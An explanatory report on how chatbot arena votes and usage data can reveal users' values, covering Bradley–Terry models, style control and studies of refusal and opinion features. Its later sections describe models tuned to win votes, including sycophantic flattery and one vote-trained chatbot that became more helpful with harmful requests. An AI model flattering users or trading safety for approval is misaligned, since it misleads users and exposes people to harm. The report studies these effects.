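# What chatbot preference votes and usage data reveal about users' values

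## What a choice between two chatbots can reveal

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to a user's request (the prompt). The companies behind these models decide how capable to make them, which requests they turn down, how plainly they tell users that they are wrong, and whether they take a side in political disputes. Users vote for one answer over another, click a thumbs-up, come back the next day or stay away, and some pay. A preference inferred from choices like these is called a revealed preference, while one that a person reports when asked is called a stated preference.

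Preference votes and usage data are plentiful, and developers already use both to train and compare models. It is much less clear whether anyone can tell from them how much users care about a model's values. Most of the difficulty is present even in a single vote, because a user chooses a whole answer, including its facts, length, tone and whatever it declined to do, and rarely explains which part decided the choice.

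### One vote, from prompt to record

Arena is a public website where people compare chatbots. Researchers, most of them at UC Berkeley, opened it in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the voting process. The user writes a prompt on any subject, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The user votes for the better answer, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until one model seems better. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and votes cast afterward don't affect the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The rankings are based on which models were paired and how the user voted, and users don't give reasons for their votes.

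Voters don't know which models they are comparing, and Chiang and colleagues filter out conversations that mention a model or its maker by name. Brand loyalty and a company's reputation for caution or frankness should therefore have little effect on votes. Voters can respond only to the values that show in the two answers.

By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had collected 9,241,799 votes on text answers from 427 models. The voters are not a representative sample of the public, and Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who like trying out new models. Some votes now come from an experiment, begun in March 2026 and described in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), that turns a tenth of the sessions in which a user is chatting with a single model into battles between two random ones. These votes have counted since May. Arena found that voters in these battles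 favoured the answer on the left of the screen, although position has nothing to do with quality, and also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. To correct for these biases, Arena added a term for each to its statistical model, as it does to adjust for style.

### The other signals, and who sees them

Developers have a good deal of evidence that Arena lacks. When OpenAI gives a small group of users a new model, it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers side by side, and patterns of use, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) adds that the company looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and presents long-term subscriptions as a result of the product being helpful.

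| Signal | What the person does | Who observes it |
|---|---|---|
| Arena vote | Picks one of two anonymous answers | Arena, which publishes part of the data and shares some with developers |
| Thumbs rating | Marks a single answer as good or bad | The developer |
| Return visit | Opens the product again after a day, a week or a month | The developer |
| Subscription | Pays, renews or cancels | The developer |
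| Survey answer | Reports an opinion, or chooses between described products | Whoever runs the survey |

Outsiders who want to study return visits or subscriptions can use only the totals that companies publish and other people's estimates. The signals also differ in what the person is comparing. An Arena voter compares two answers to the same prompt side by side, while someone who clicks a thumbs-down compares one answer with what they expected. Someone who cancels a subscription is weighing months of answers against the price, rival products and perhaps an employer's free licence, and a single refusal may or may not have affected the decision.

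Arena has begun to use evidence other than votes. In June 2026 it launched a ranking of models that carry out multi-step tasks, which draws on behaviour such as whether users download the resulting file, ask for another attempt or express disapproval.

### Values, style, flattery and capability

In this report, capability means how correctly and completely a model does the task. Style means how it presents the answer, including length, formatting, tone and emoji. A value attribute is behaviour that reflects a judgement about what is right or important, such as what the model refuses, how candid it is, or whether it takes sides. Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, means agreeing with, praising or validating users more than the facts or merits warrant. OpenAI also uses "sycophancy" to describe a model fuelling a user's anger or urging an impulsive decision.

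These categories overlap. Flattery looks like a warm tone, but it is also a lapse of candour, and it is a factual error when it endorses a false belief. A refusal (an answer that declines the request) may reflect an ethical judgement or only a technical limit, such as a file the model can't open.

A warning in a medical answer can be a matter of quality, style or values. If a user describes chest pain that needs urgent attention, telling him to see a doctor at once is part of a correct answer. If the same stock sentence closes every reply about vitamins, it is closer to style, because it adds a few words and a more guarded tone. The warning is a value attribute to the extent that the developer has decided how much medical risk people should take on a chatbot's advice. The medical literature does not agree on how to classify these warnings. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety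 Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) treats disclaimers as a safety feature that developers should not be free to omit. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* treats a generic disclaimer or referral as a minimum standard of quality, but acknowledges that cautious referrals could lead to unnecessary doctor visits.

It is also hard to establish how often models give such warnings. The first of those papers reports that disclaimers fell from 26.3% of answers to medical questions in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. But *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, which tested models including ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on low back pain, found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions and 28% of answers to questions with images. These figures can't all describe one fixed trait of recent models. The teams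 used different questions and probably counted different things as disclaimers. Anyone who wants to estimate users' taste for warnings therefore needs a rule for classifying warnings before collecting votes. One workable rule is to delete the warning and ask whether the answer becomes wrong, only becomes shorter, or now leaves to the user a decision that the developer wanted to influence.

### From attributes to votes

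Economists and statisticians usually analyse choices like these with a random utility model. Each option gets a total score, which is a weighted sum of its attributes plus an element of chance, and the person picks the option with the higher total. For an answer A:

```
total(A) = S(A) + chance(A)
S(A) = w1 × capability(A) + w2 × candour(A) + w3 × length(A) + ...
```

The analyst is trying to estimate the weights w1, w2 and so on. A positive w2 means that candour attracts votes, a negative w2 means that it loses votes, and a w2 of zero means that voters do not care about it. The chance term covers everything the analyst has not measured, such as a voter's passing mood or an accidental click.

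A beats B when S(A) + chance(A) is larger than S(B) + chance(B). Rearranged, A wins when chance(B) − chance(A) is smaller than S(A) − S(B), so the probability of a win depends only on the difference between the two scores. To turn that difference into a number, one has to assume a shape for the chance terms. The usual assumption is that they are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, under which the probability that a term stays below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Now write a for e^S(A) and b for e^S(B). Take each possible total x for A, multiply its probability density by the probability that B's total falls short of x, and add up over all x. With t standing for e^(−x), the sum is an easy integral:

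```
P(A beats B) = ∫ a × exp(−t(a + b)) dt,  for t from 0 to infinity
             = a / (a + b)
             = 1 / (1 + e^−(S(A) − S(B)))
```

The last line is the logistic function of the score difference. It is also the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Arena uses this model to turn millions of pairwise votes into one strength score per chatbot. Other assumptions about chance give other curves, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a wider family of models with random scores.

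Odds make the formula easier to use. If A takes 75 votes out of 100, its odds are 75 to 25, or 3. In the Bradley–Terry model the odds are a/b, and their natural logarithm, the log-odds, is exactly S(A) − S(B). An even split gives log-odds of 0, a 60% share about 0.4, a 69% share about 0.8, and a 40% share about −0.4. Each extra unit of an attribute changes the log-odds by a fixed amount, that attribute's weight, while its effect on the percentage varies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) can therefore describe estimating the weights as a logistic regression on differences. The analyst records how far the two answers differ on each attribute and looks for the weights that best predict which one won.

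The gaps at the top of the ranking are small. In November 2026, Arena's top model had 1,527 points and the fifteenth had 1,493. If the points follow the chess convention, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, the top model would get about 55% of the votes between the two. A modest preference among voters for longer answers or fewer refusals could therefore reorder all fifteen models.

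According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model assumes that preferences never run in a circle, that one number per answer sums up everything a person likes about it, that only differences between those numbers count, and that it doesn't matter who is judging. These assumptions often fail in practice. The basic formula also has no outcome for a tie. When two chatbots both refuse a request and an annoyed user presses "both are bad", the user has expressed a clear view about refusals, but the difference between the two scores doesn't reflect it.

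### When the votes fit more than one explanation

Data identify a set of weights if an unlimited amount of data would rule out every other set. Arena votes can fall far short of this. Suppose model A beats model B with 69% of the votes, which is log-odds of 0.8. A is one unit higher than B in both capability and candour, and the two are otherwise alike. The weights on capability and candour must then sum to 0.8, but any pair with that sum fits the votes perfectly. Now suppose that a second pair of answers differs only by one unit of candour, and that the more candid answer wins 40% of the votes.

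| Weight on capability | Weight on candour | Predicted share for A over B | Predicted share for the more candid answer in the second pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 69% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 69% | 60% |
| 1.2 | −0.4 | 69% | 40% |

Judging by the votes between A and B alone, users might be indifferent to candour, might like it as much as capability, or might dislike it but put up with it because A is so much more capable. The votes on the second pair fit only the last of these. More votes between A and B would measure the vote share more precisely, but they would still fit all three rows of the table. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets a minimum of 1,000 votes before a model enters the ranking, which is enough to estimate a 40% share to within about three percentage points either way. Nine million votes would make that estimate almost exact.

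A second pair that differs by one unit of capability and two of candour would also work, because it gives a second equation with the same two unknowns. We can't solve for the unknowns if candour and capability differ in the same proportion in every pair.

The example describes voters only as a group. A 40% share could mean that nearly everyone finds candour mildly off-putting, or that two in five voters love it and the rest hate it. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires several votes from the same person.

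Even the weights that the data do identify are only relative. Adding 100 points to every model's score changes no predicted vote, so analysts fix the zero by convention. Chiang and colleagues set one model's score to zero, while *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes all the scores sum to zero. The size of the weights is also set by convention, because doubling every weight and the chance term leaves every choice unchanged. A crowd that reads more carefully might therefore yield weights of 2.4 and −0.8 with the same tastes as the crowd in the table. The ratio of the weights stays the same, with one unit of candour lowering a model's score by a third as much as one unit of capability raises it. If price is one of the attributes, the ratio of another attribute's weight to the price weight gives that attribute's value in money. The analyst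 also defines the units, so "users care three times as much about capability" means little until one knows what a unit of each looks like in a chatbot's answer.

### What evidence about values has to satisfy

A person's choice between two chatbots is evidence of how much they care about a value only if the chatbots differ on that value, the person can perceive the difference, and nothing else that matters to them differs along with it.

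Fewer votes involve a choice between different values than the total suggests. Two models asked to fix a Python script have little opportunity to show different values, even if their refusal policies differ widely. Chiang and colleagues found that a moderation filter flagged 3% of user requests as unsafe. That is a crude indicator, since many disputes about values involve nothing unsafe, but it suggests that requests that reveal differences in refusal policies make up a small part of the data.

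Voters sometimes miss even differences in capability. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a sample of battles again, blind, with a search engine to check the facts and three to five minutes for each. The original voters agreed with these experts in 73% to 83% of cases, and the experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. The researchers attributed most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. A political slant is probably harder to spot than a factual error, because a voter sees only two answers and the slant may lie in what an answer leaves out or show up only over dozens of answers.

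The hardest requirement to meet is that nothing else vary. A confounder is something that affects both the feature under study and the choice, and so creates a false association between them. A company that releases a new model has often changed its training data, tone and refusal policy together, so the votes reflect the combined effect. An analyst can adjust only for the attributes that someone has measured. The example simplified matters by using two answers that differed only in candour. In practice, an answer that tells a user his business plan is weak also praises him less, and it may well be longer because it gives reasons. A 40% share for that answer would therefore reflect users' combined response to its candour, its reduced praise and its length.

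## How style control adjusts arena rankings

Length and formatting are the easiest confounders to adjust for, because a program can count the words, headings and bold phrases in an answer. Arena's style control adds the measured differences in style to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the scores describe how chatbots would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting. Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang of LMSYS, the research group that ran Arena at the time, introduced the method in *Does style matter?* (2024). They wanted to explain why GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, ranked so high, and why Claude ranked lower than people's experience of it suggested.

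### From votes to adjusted scores

Each vote becomes a row in a table with one column per model. The row holds +1 for the model that answered on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. The outcome is 1 if the left answer won and 0 if the right one did. A logistic regression of the outcomes on these columns gives each model its ordinary Bradley–Terry score.

Style control adds four more columns. LMSYS measured each answer's length in tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) and counted its headers, bold passages and lists. These last three come from markdown, a simple markup that chat websites display as formatted text. For each feature, the new column holds the difference between the two answers divided by their sum:

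```
style difference = (count in A − count in B) / (count in A + count in B)
```

Dividing by the sum expresses the difference as a share of the total. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or about 0.02, which a reader would hardly notice. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens also differ by 20 tokens, but one is twice as long, so the result is 20/60, or about 0.33. The analyst then rescales each column so that one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely that difference varies across battles. This makes the coefficients for length and headers directly comparable.

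A single regression estimates the model scores and the style coefficients together:

```
log-odds that A beats B = score(A) − score(B)
                          + g1 × length difference + g2 × header difference
                          + g3 × bold difference   + g4 × list difference
```

When two answers match in length and formatting, the four style terms are zero and only the scores remain. One can therefore read an adjusted score as a forecast for a contest between such answers.

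The length coefficient comes mainly from variation within each model's own answers, or whether a model wins more often than usual when it writes more than usual. If each model always wrote answers of its own fixed length, the regression could barely separate the effect of length from the model's other merits. Suppose that model A takes 60% of the votes against model B, which is log-odds of 0.41, and that A's answers are on average one standard deviation longer. With a length coefficient of 0.25, length accounts for 0.25 of the 0.41, and the remaining 0.16 corresponds to a vote share of about 54% at equal length.

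### The first results

The coefficients from August 2024 depended on which features the regression included.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length affected votes much more than formatting did. Its coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival has 28% higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even contest into 56 to 44. An equivalent difference in lists raised the odds by only 3%. The formatting coefficients were roughly two to four times as large when the regression left out length. Long answers tend to contain more lists and bold type, so those coefficients then partly reflected the effect of length.

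With all four features included, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to eleventh, and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell from sixth to eighteenth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth, and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth. Adjusting for formatting alone also put GPT-4o-mini in eleventh place, while adjusting for length alone moved it only to eighth, even though length had by far the largest coefficient. How far a model falls depends on both the coefficient and how much the model's style differs from its rivals', and GPT-4o-mini probably stood out more for its formatting than for its length.

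LMSYS described the analysis as observational. A model that explains its reasoning step by step writes longer and often more accurate answers, so the length coefficient partly reflects voters' preference for accuracy.

### Tone, waiting time and Arena's present practice

In April 2025 Arena, then called LMArena, extended the method to tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. It counted emoji and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the chatbot's messages in each conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, which Arena suspected was because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. Once the regression included tone and emoji, Grok-3 and an experimental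 version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, added waiting time to the factors its ranking adjusts for. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking built into a chat application, which occasionally shows users an anonymous rival answer next to one from the model they are already using. Answers won 20% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens shorter than the rival answer and 67% when they were 2,000 tokens longer. Users also voted more often for the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI guessed that users take a long wait as a sign of careful work, but allowed that some unmeasured factor could be responsible.

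Adjusting for loading time alone dropped the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons at length before answering, from second place to seventh. If the reasoning made the answers both slower and better, the adjustment also removed some of the credit for better answers. A style coefficient is therefore a poor guide to what people like, and subtracting it does not always remove a bias.

Arena has shown the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The one documented exception is the ranking of models that search the web, which Arena returned to the plain Bradley–Terry model in August 2025 because it noticed that style affected those votes differently. Arena also gives more weight to rare kinds of battles so that heavily sampled models don't dominate the estimates. The code is public, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* includes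 a worked example of the style-controlled ranking.

The coefficients vary considerably. Huang and colleagues had ten AI systems each train a chatbot from the same base model, then asked people at a conference and online to compare the chatbots blind. They repeated the comparison after a second round of training and estimated Arena's four coefficients separately for each round.

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | First round, 2026 | Second round, 2026 |
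|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

Each round had only about a thousand usable votes, so the margins of error are wide. In the first round, the interval for the effect of length included zero, even though the longer answer had won 72% of the decisive votes. The regression assigned much of that advantage to the coefficients for lists and bold type and to the scores of the models that wrote more. Any estimate of "the effect of length" from a single arena therefore depends on which models took part and what else the regression included.

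### The French votes

The most detailed estimates come from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes on French conversations in which the user picked a winner. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA. In 11% of the conversations the user kept chatting after the vote, so the researchers reconstructed and measured only the text that was on screen when the user voted.

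They looked at readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary as well as length and markdown. They measured variety as the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 words, which hardly depends on the answer's length. They standardised the plain difference between two answers, whereas LMSYS had used the relative difference, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Arena's. The table shows how the odds of winning change with a difference of one standard deviation, from regressions that all include the models' own scores.

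| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

In an even contest, the +19.0% effect for bold text raises the odds of winning from 1 to 1.19, a vote share of 54.3% (1.19/2.19). On the rating scale, where 400 points stand for ten-to-one odds, this advantage equals about 30 points (400 × log10(1.19)), nearly the whole gap between Arena's first and fifteenth models. In the fullest regression, the effect for bold falls to 11.0%, a vote share of 52.6% and about 18 points.

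Almost every estimate shrinks as more features are added to the regression. Headers and lists lose about 60% of their apparent effect once the other formatting features are included, because the same answers tend to have all of them. Only bold type and variety of vocabulary kept a sizeable association in every version the researchers tried. They don't claim that voters enjoy a rich vocabulary, since technical terms and other subject-specific words also raise the measure of variety.

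Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and its more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. But adding length and language to the regression barely improved its predictions. The full regression picked the right winner in 64.2% of battles, compared with 63.5% for the one with formatting alone, and it was tested on the same votes the researchers had used to fit it.

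The effect of formatting also varied with the conversation. In the regression with formatting alone, bold type raised a response's odds of winning by 30.1% when the user voted after a single question and by 7.4% after a longer conversation. Users choose whether to continue, so this doesn't prove that longer conversations make people care less about formatting. In conversations about politics and government, where users' values are likely to show, the estimate for bold was 63.7%. Estimates for the smaller subject groups have wide margins of error, but applying the overall coefficient to political questions might leave much of the formatting effect in the scores.

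### Does the adjustment remove a bias or remove quality?

Formatting and length may sway voters regardless of content, in which case style control removes a bias. Alternatively, stronger models may organise their answers better and cover more ground, so style control would remove part of what makes those models better. Zilinskas and colleagues found that models with higher unadjusted ratings tended to use more formatting (a correlation of 0.60), which both explanations predict.

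Work on automatic judges gives some support to the first. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily length could inflate the result. They asked one version of GPT-4 to answer either as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible, and its win rate went from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their remedy, which LMSYS cites as a precedent for its own, is a logistic regression with three parts:

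```
log-odds of a win = model term + length coefficient × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation)
                    + instruction term
```

"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" uses a regression to predict which of two models' answers will be preferred. Its length term uses a tanh function, which flattens out so that each further increase in length counts for less, and its instruction term allows for some tasks suiting one model better than another. Setting the length term to zero after fitting gives the win rate expected if both models had written equally long answers. When GPT-4 was prompted to be more or less verbose, its adjusted win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The adjustment also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

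The better match shows that GPT-4 Turbo favoured length more than Arena's human voters did, not that those voters overvalue it. Arena had no style control when Dubois and colleagues made the comparison, so the ranking they were trying to match included whatever liking for long answers its voters had.

There is also evidence that formatting helps readers. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they had learned. Those studies tested learning from teaching materials, which is a different task from choosing between two chatbots. Still, a voter who prefers the answer with headings may have found it easier to use.

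One way to test the two explanations is to compare the rankings with capability tests that don't depend on votes. If style control mostly removed a bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with these tests, but in the French data it agreed less. For the 38 models that appeared in both, the unadjusted ranking had a rank correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.703, and adjusting for everything lowered it to 0.635. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation slightly on all seven benchmarks the researchers could use, though each difference was small enough to be chance. Huang and colleagues found much the same with their ten models, where the correlation between benchmark results and human ratings was 0.73 before style control and 0.72 after.

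This is weak evidence against the bias explanation. The comparison left out some of the models that moved furthest, including GPT-5.3, which rose from 47th place to first on Compar:IA's live site when the researchers switched style control on. Many readers will find first place more plausible because of GPT-5.3's reputation, but the ranking was supposed to check that reputation. Science and mathematics benchmarks also don't measure how easy an answer is to follow, so style control could remove a real bias towards bold type without bringing the ranking closer to benchmark results.

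A randomised experiment would separate the two explanations better. Researchers could remove the markup from an answer without changing its words, then show each voter one of the two versions at random against the same rival answer. Any systematic difference in vote share would come from the markup. If bold type still raised the odds by something like 19%, formatting would be influencing voters directly, but if the difference disappeared, the association in the French votes would have come from better answers that also contained more bold. Length is harder to randomise because doubling an answer adds either padding or information, though researchers could test each separately.

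LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and markdown, and two years later Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment. Dubois and colleagues did something close to this by having the same model write both short and long answers. But another language model judged the answers, not people, and asking for more detail changes an answer's content as well as its length.

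Even a clean experiment would not settle the whole dispute, because it is partly about what a ranking is for. Suppose markup wins votes by helping people find what they need. That effect belongs in a ranking of which chatbots people will find most useful, but not in one of which chatbots are most often right. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing rankings with and without the effect, which seems sensible because the difference at least shows how much the choice matters.

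### What is left in the adjusted score

For anyone studying values, style control has a more basic limitation. LMSYS expected the adjusted score to reflect a model's "intrinsic ability" more closely. Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading it as pure skill, and the equation bears them out. The regression has one column per model, and each model brings its capability and its values to every battle together. In the notation used earlier for weights, the adjusted gap is:

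```
score(A) − score(B) = w1 × capability gap + w2 × candour gap + every other unmeasured gap
```

As in the earlier example, many pairs of weights on capability and candour would fit the same gap. Style control doesn't narrow them down, because the regression includes no measure of candour. One could infer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rise after the adjustment that its shorter or plainer answers had hurt its unadjusted ranking, but not whether voters approved of its values.

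Comparing style-adjusted scores with benchmark results would control for some differences in capability too. With correlations of around 0.7, much of the variation in adjusted scores would remain unexplained. Users' values would account for only part of it. The rest would come from skills that the benchmarks don't test, such as writing natural French, along with unmeasured style and chance.

Style control can also remove some of the effect of values. In the sentiment analysis, Arena's instructions to Gemini defined a negative tone as slightly dismissive or mildly critical, and a very positive one as highly encouraging. Arena told Gemini to ignore how positive or negative the subject matter was, but an answer that tells a user his business plan is weak could still easily count as mildly critical. If such answers lose votes, style control attributes some of the loss to tone, which raises the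 candid model's adjusted score. The same can happen with length, since refusals are usually short. An adjusted ranking may therefore understate how many votes a developer loses because of its choices about values. To estimate that loss, an analyst would have to measure the value attribute in each answer and include it in the regression as a separate variable, as LMSYS did for length.

### Models tuned to win votes

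Developers can see the votes and train their models to win them. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in Arena that differed from the one it released to the public. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena added the public version to the site and tightened its policies. The customised version was the same experimental Llama model that fell in the rankings when Arena adjusted for tone and emoji, so at least some of its appeal to voters came from its style.

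Developers also test unreleased models on Arena under code names, and LMArena had counted more than 300 such tests by the spring of 2025. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argued that this favours large companies, which can try many private variants and publish only the best. Part of the advantage is luck, because the highest scorer among 50 equally good variants has probably had a fortunate run of votes. Arena replied that this luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, that it fades as new votes come in, and that any larger gain must come from real improvement in the model.

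That reply deals with luck, but "improvement" here means winning more votes. If one of the 50 variants scores higher because it is warmer or more agreeable, it will keep its lead in new votes. Style control would remove that lead only to the extent that the regression measures the features behind it. Dubois and colleagues make a related point about automatic benchmarks, where a feature such as length can predict human preference well at first but less well once developers start optimising for it.

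In the second round of *RSI Arena*, each of the ten AI systems received between 213 and 276 of its own chatbot's battles, with the votes, and had three days to improve the chatbot. Even after adjustment for style, eight of the ten chatbots improved relative to a reference model from NVIDIA. The chatbot that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained went from 207 points behind the reference model to 35 points behind, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Many of its early answers were very short, so the longer ones may well have been better. A single length coefficient may also fit such a large change poorly and leave some of the effect of length in the chatbot's score.

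Across the ten chatbots, gains in human ratings had no clear relation to gains on benchmarks. The chatbot trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points relative to the reference model after adjustment for style. Over the same three days, its score on StrongREJECT, a test of how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Its answers also became longer, and the AI systems that trained the chatbots were free to use other data, so it is unclear whether voters' preferences caused this rise. An analyst who saw only the adjusted scores would have concluded that the model had improved, without knowing that it also gave more help with harmful requests.

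Tuning models to win votes also makes later votes less informative about values. A developer who does this will tend to strengthen every feature that attracts votes, so length, warmth and agreeableness increasingly appear in the same models and their effects become harder to separate statistically. If voters dislike candour and developers respond by training it away, fewer candid answers will be left to vote on, and candour's effect on votes will become harder to estimate however many votes come in.

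## Which values leave a trace in arena votes

The regressions behind style control include only features that someone chose to measure in advance. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead used a program to find differences between paired answers, then tested which ones predicted people's choices. They applied the method to seven datasets of human judgments, including one of Arena votes, and several of the features it found relate to values.

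### Three steps from answers to preferences

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. For each pair of answers, Movva and colleagues first subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's, which gave 1,536 numbers that describe how the answers differ but that people can't interpret. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that summarises each difference with a few features and rebuilds the original numbers from them. Theirs had 32 features, of which about four were active for a typical pair. Because there are so few, each feature tends to capture one recognisable contrast, and its sign shows which answer has more of it.

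In the second step, GPT-5 looked at five pairs in which a feature was especially strong and wrote a short description, such as "uses emojis". A smaller version of GPT-5 then read 300 other pairs and judged which answer fitted the description better. The researchers kept a description only if these judgments matched the feature's values more closely than chance would explain. On average, about 20 of the 32 features in a dataset passed.

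Only the third step uses people's choices. For each feature, the researchers ran a logistic regression like the one behind style control, using the differences in that feature and in word count as predictors. They converted the feature's coefficient into a change in win rate, comparing pairs in which A has more of the feature with pairs in which B does, at the same length. Because they had shuffled which answer counted as A and left out ties, a change of −31 percentage points means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 35 of every 100 decided votes and its rival about 65.

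On the Arena data, these features predicted votes almost as well as a language model trained for that purpose. The features scored 0.700 and the trained model 0.716, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. On HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant, the scores were 0.587 and 0.789, so the features missed much of what decided those choices.

Unlike style control, each regression holds only length fixed, so the estimate for refusals also includes the effect of anything that tends to accompany them, such as a lecturing tone. Movva and colleagues describe the features as correlates of people's choices, not necessarily causes. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics and coding, because correctness might dominate the choices there and embeddings are unlikely to capture it.

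### What the answers allow a vote to show

Without using the votes, the first two steps find what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the features on which paired answers differ often enough for people to choose between them. The third step finds expressed preferences, the features that predict which answer people chose.

The values that votes can reveal depend on how the answers were generated. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations that touch on values. PRISM took its answers from 21 models, and they differed mainly in tone and in whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment prompted a single model to write four answers with diverse values. Those answers were fairly uniform in style but differed in substance, such as whether they mentioned the environment or social justice. An analyst using only PRISM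 would therefore learn whether people prefer neutral answers, but little about whether they favor environmentalism.

The features that bear most directly on values gave these results:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 points | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 points | 9% |
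| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 points | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 points | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points | 13% |

Refusal had the largest effect of any feature in the Arena data, ahead of the +19 points for headings, lists and bold type.

### Values, poor fit and the way the answers were made

Much of the 34-point loss for environmental concerns in Community Alignment probably reflects answers that strayed from the request, rather than hostility to those concerns. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves at the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the comparisons, they found that sustainability usually had little to do with the request. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer urged them to rent or buy second-hand. Another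 wanted help building a website, and the losing answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting. The model had been told to write answers with different values, so it raised sustainability where few people would expect it.

Some of the dislike may still reflect values, because its strength varied with annotators' political leaning and country by more than chance would explain. If an irrelevant answer annoyed everyone equally, politics should have made little difference. To separate values from annoyance at irrelevance, one would need requests to which sustainability is plainly relevant, such as a question about how to heat a house.

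The PRISM results look more like a judgment about conduct. Annotators marked down answers that declined to take any position or asserted a definite opinion. They favoured a neutral tone (+9 points) and concrete information in reply to questions about abortion (+11 points). Movva and colleagues conclude that annotators wanted the model to respond, but with the right amount of balance. This is a problem for the simplest random utility model, which gives each attribute one weight. Suppose an analyst scores answers −1 for declining to comment, 0 for presenting several views and +1 for taking a side. If people prefer the middle, the losses at the two ends largely cancel out, and the estimated weight can be near zero even though people care a good deal. The analyst therefore has to give each kind of answer its own term. Even then, an answer that declines to take a position may lose because it contains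 no information, not because it is neutral.

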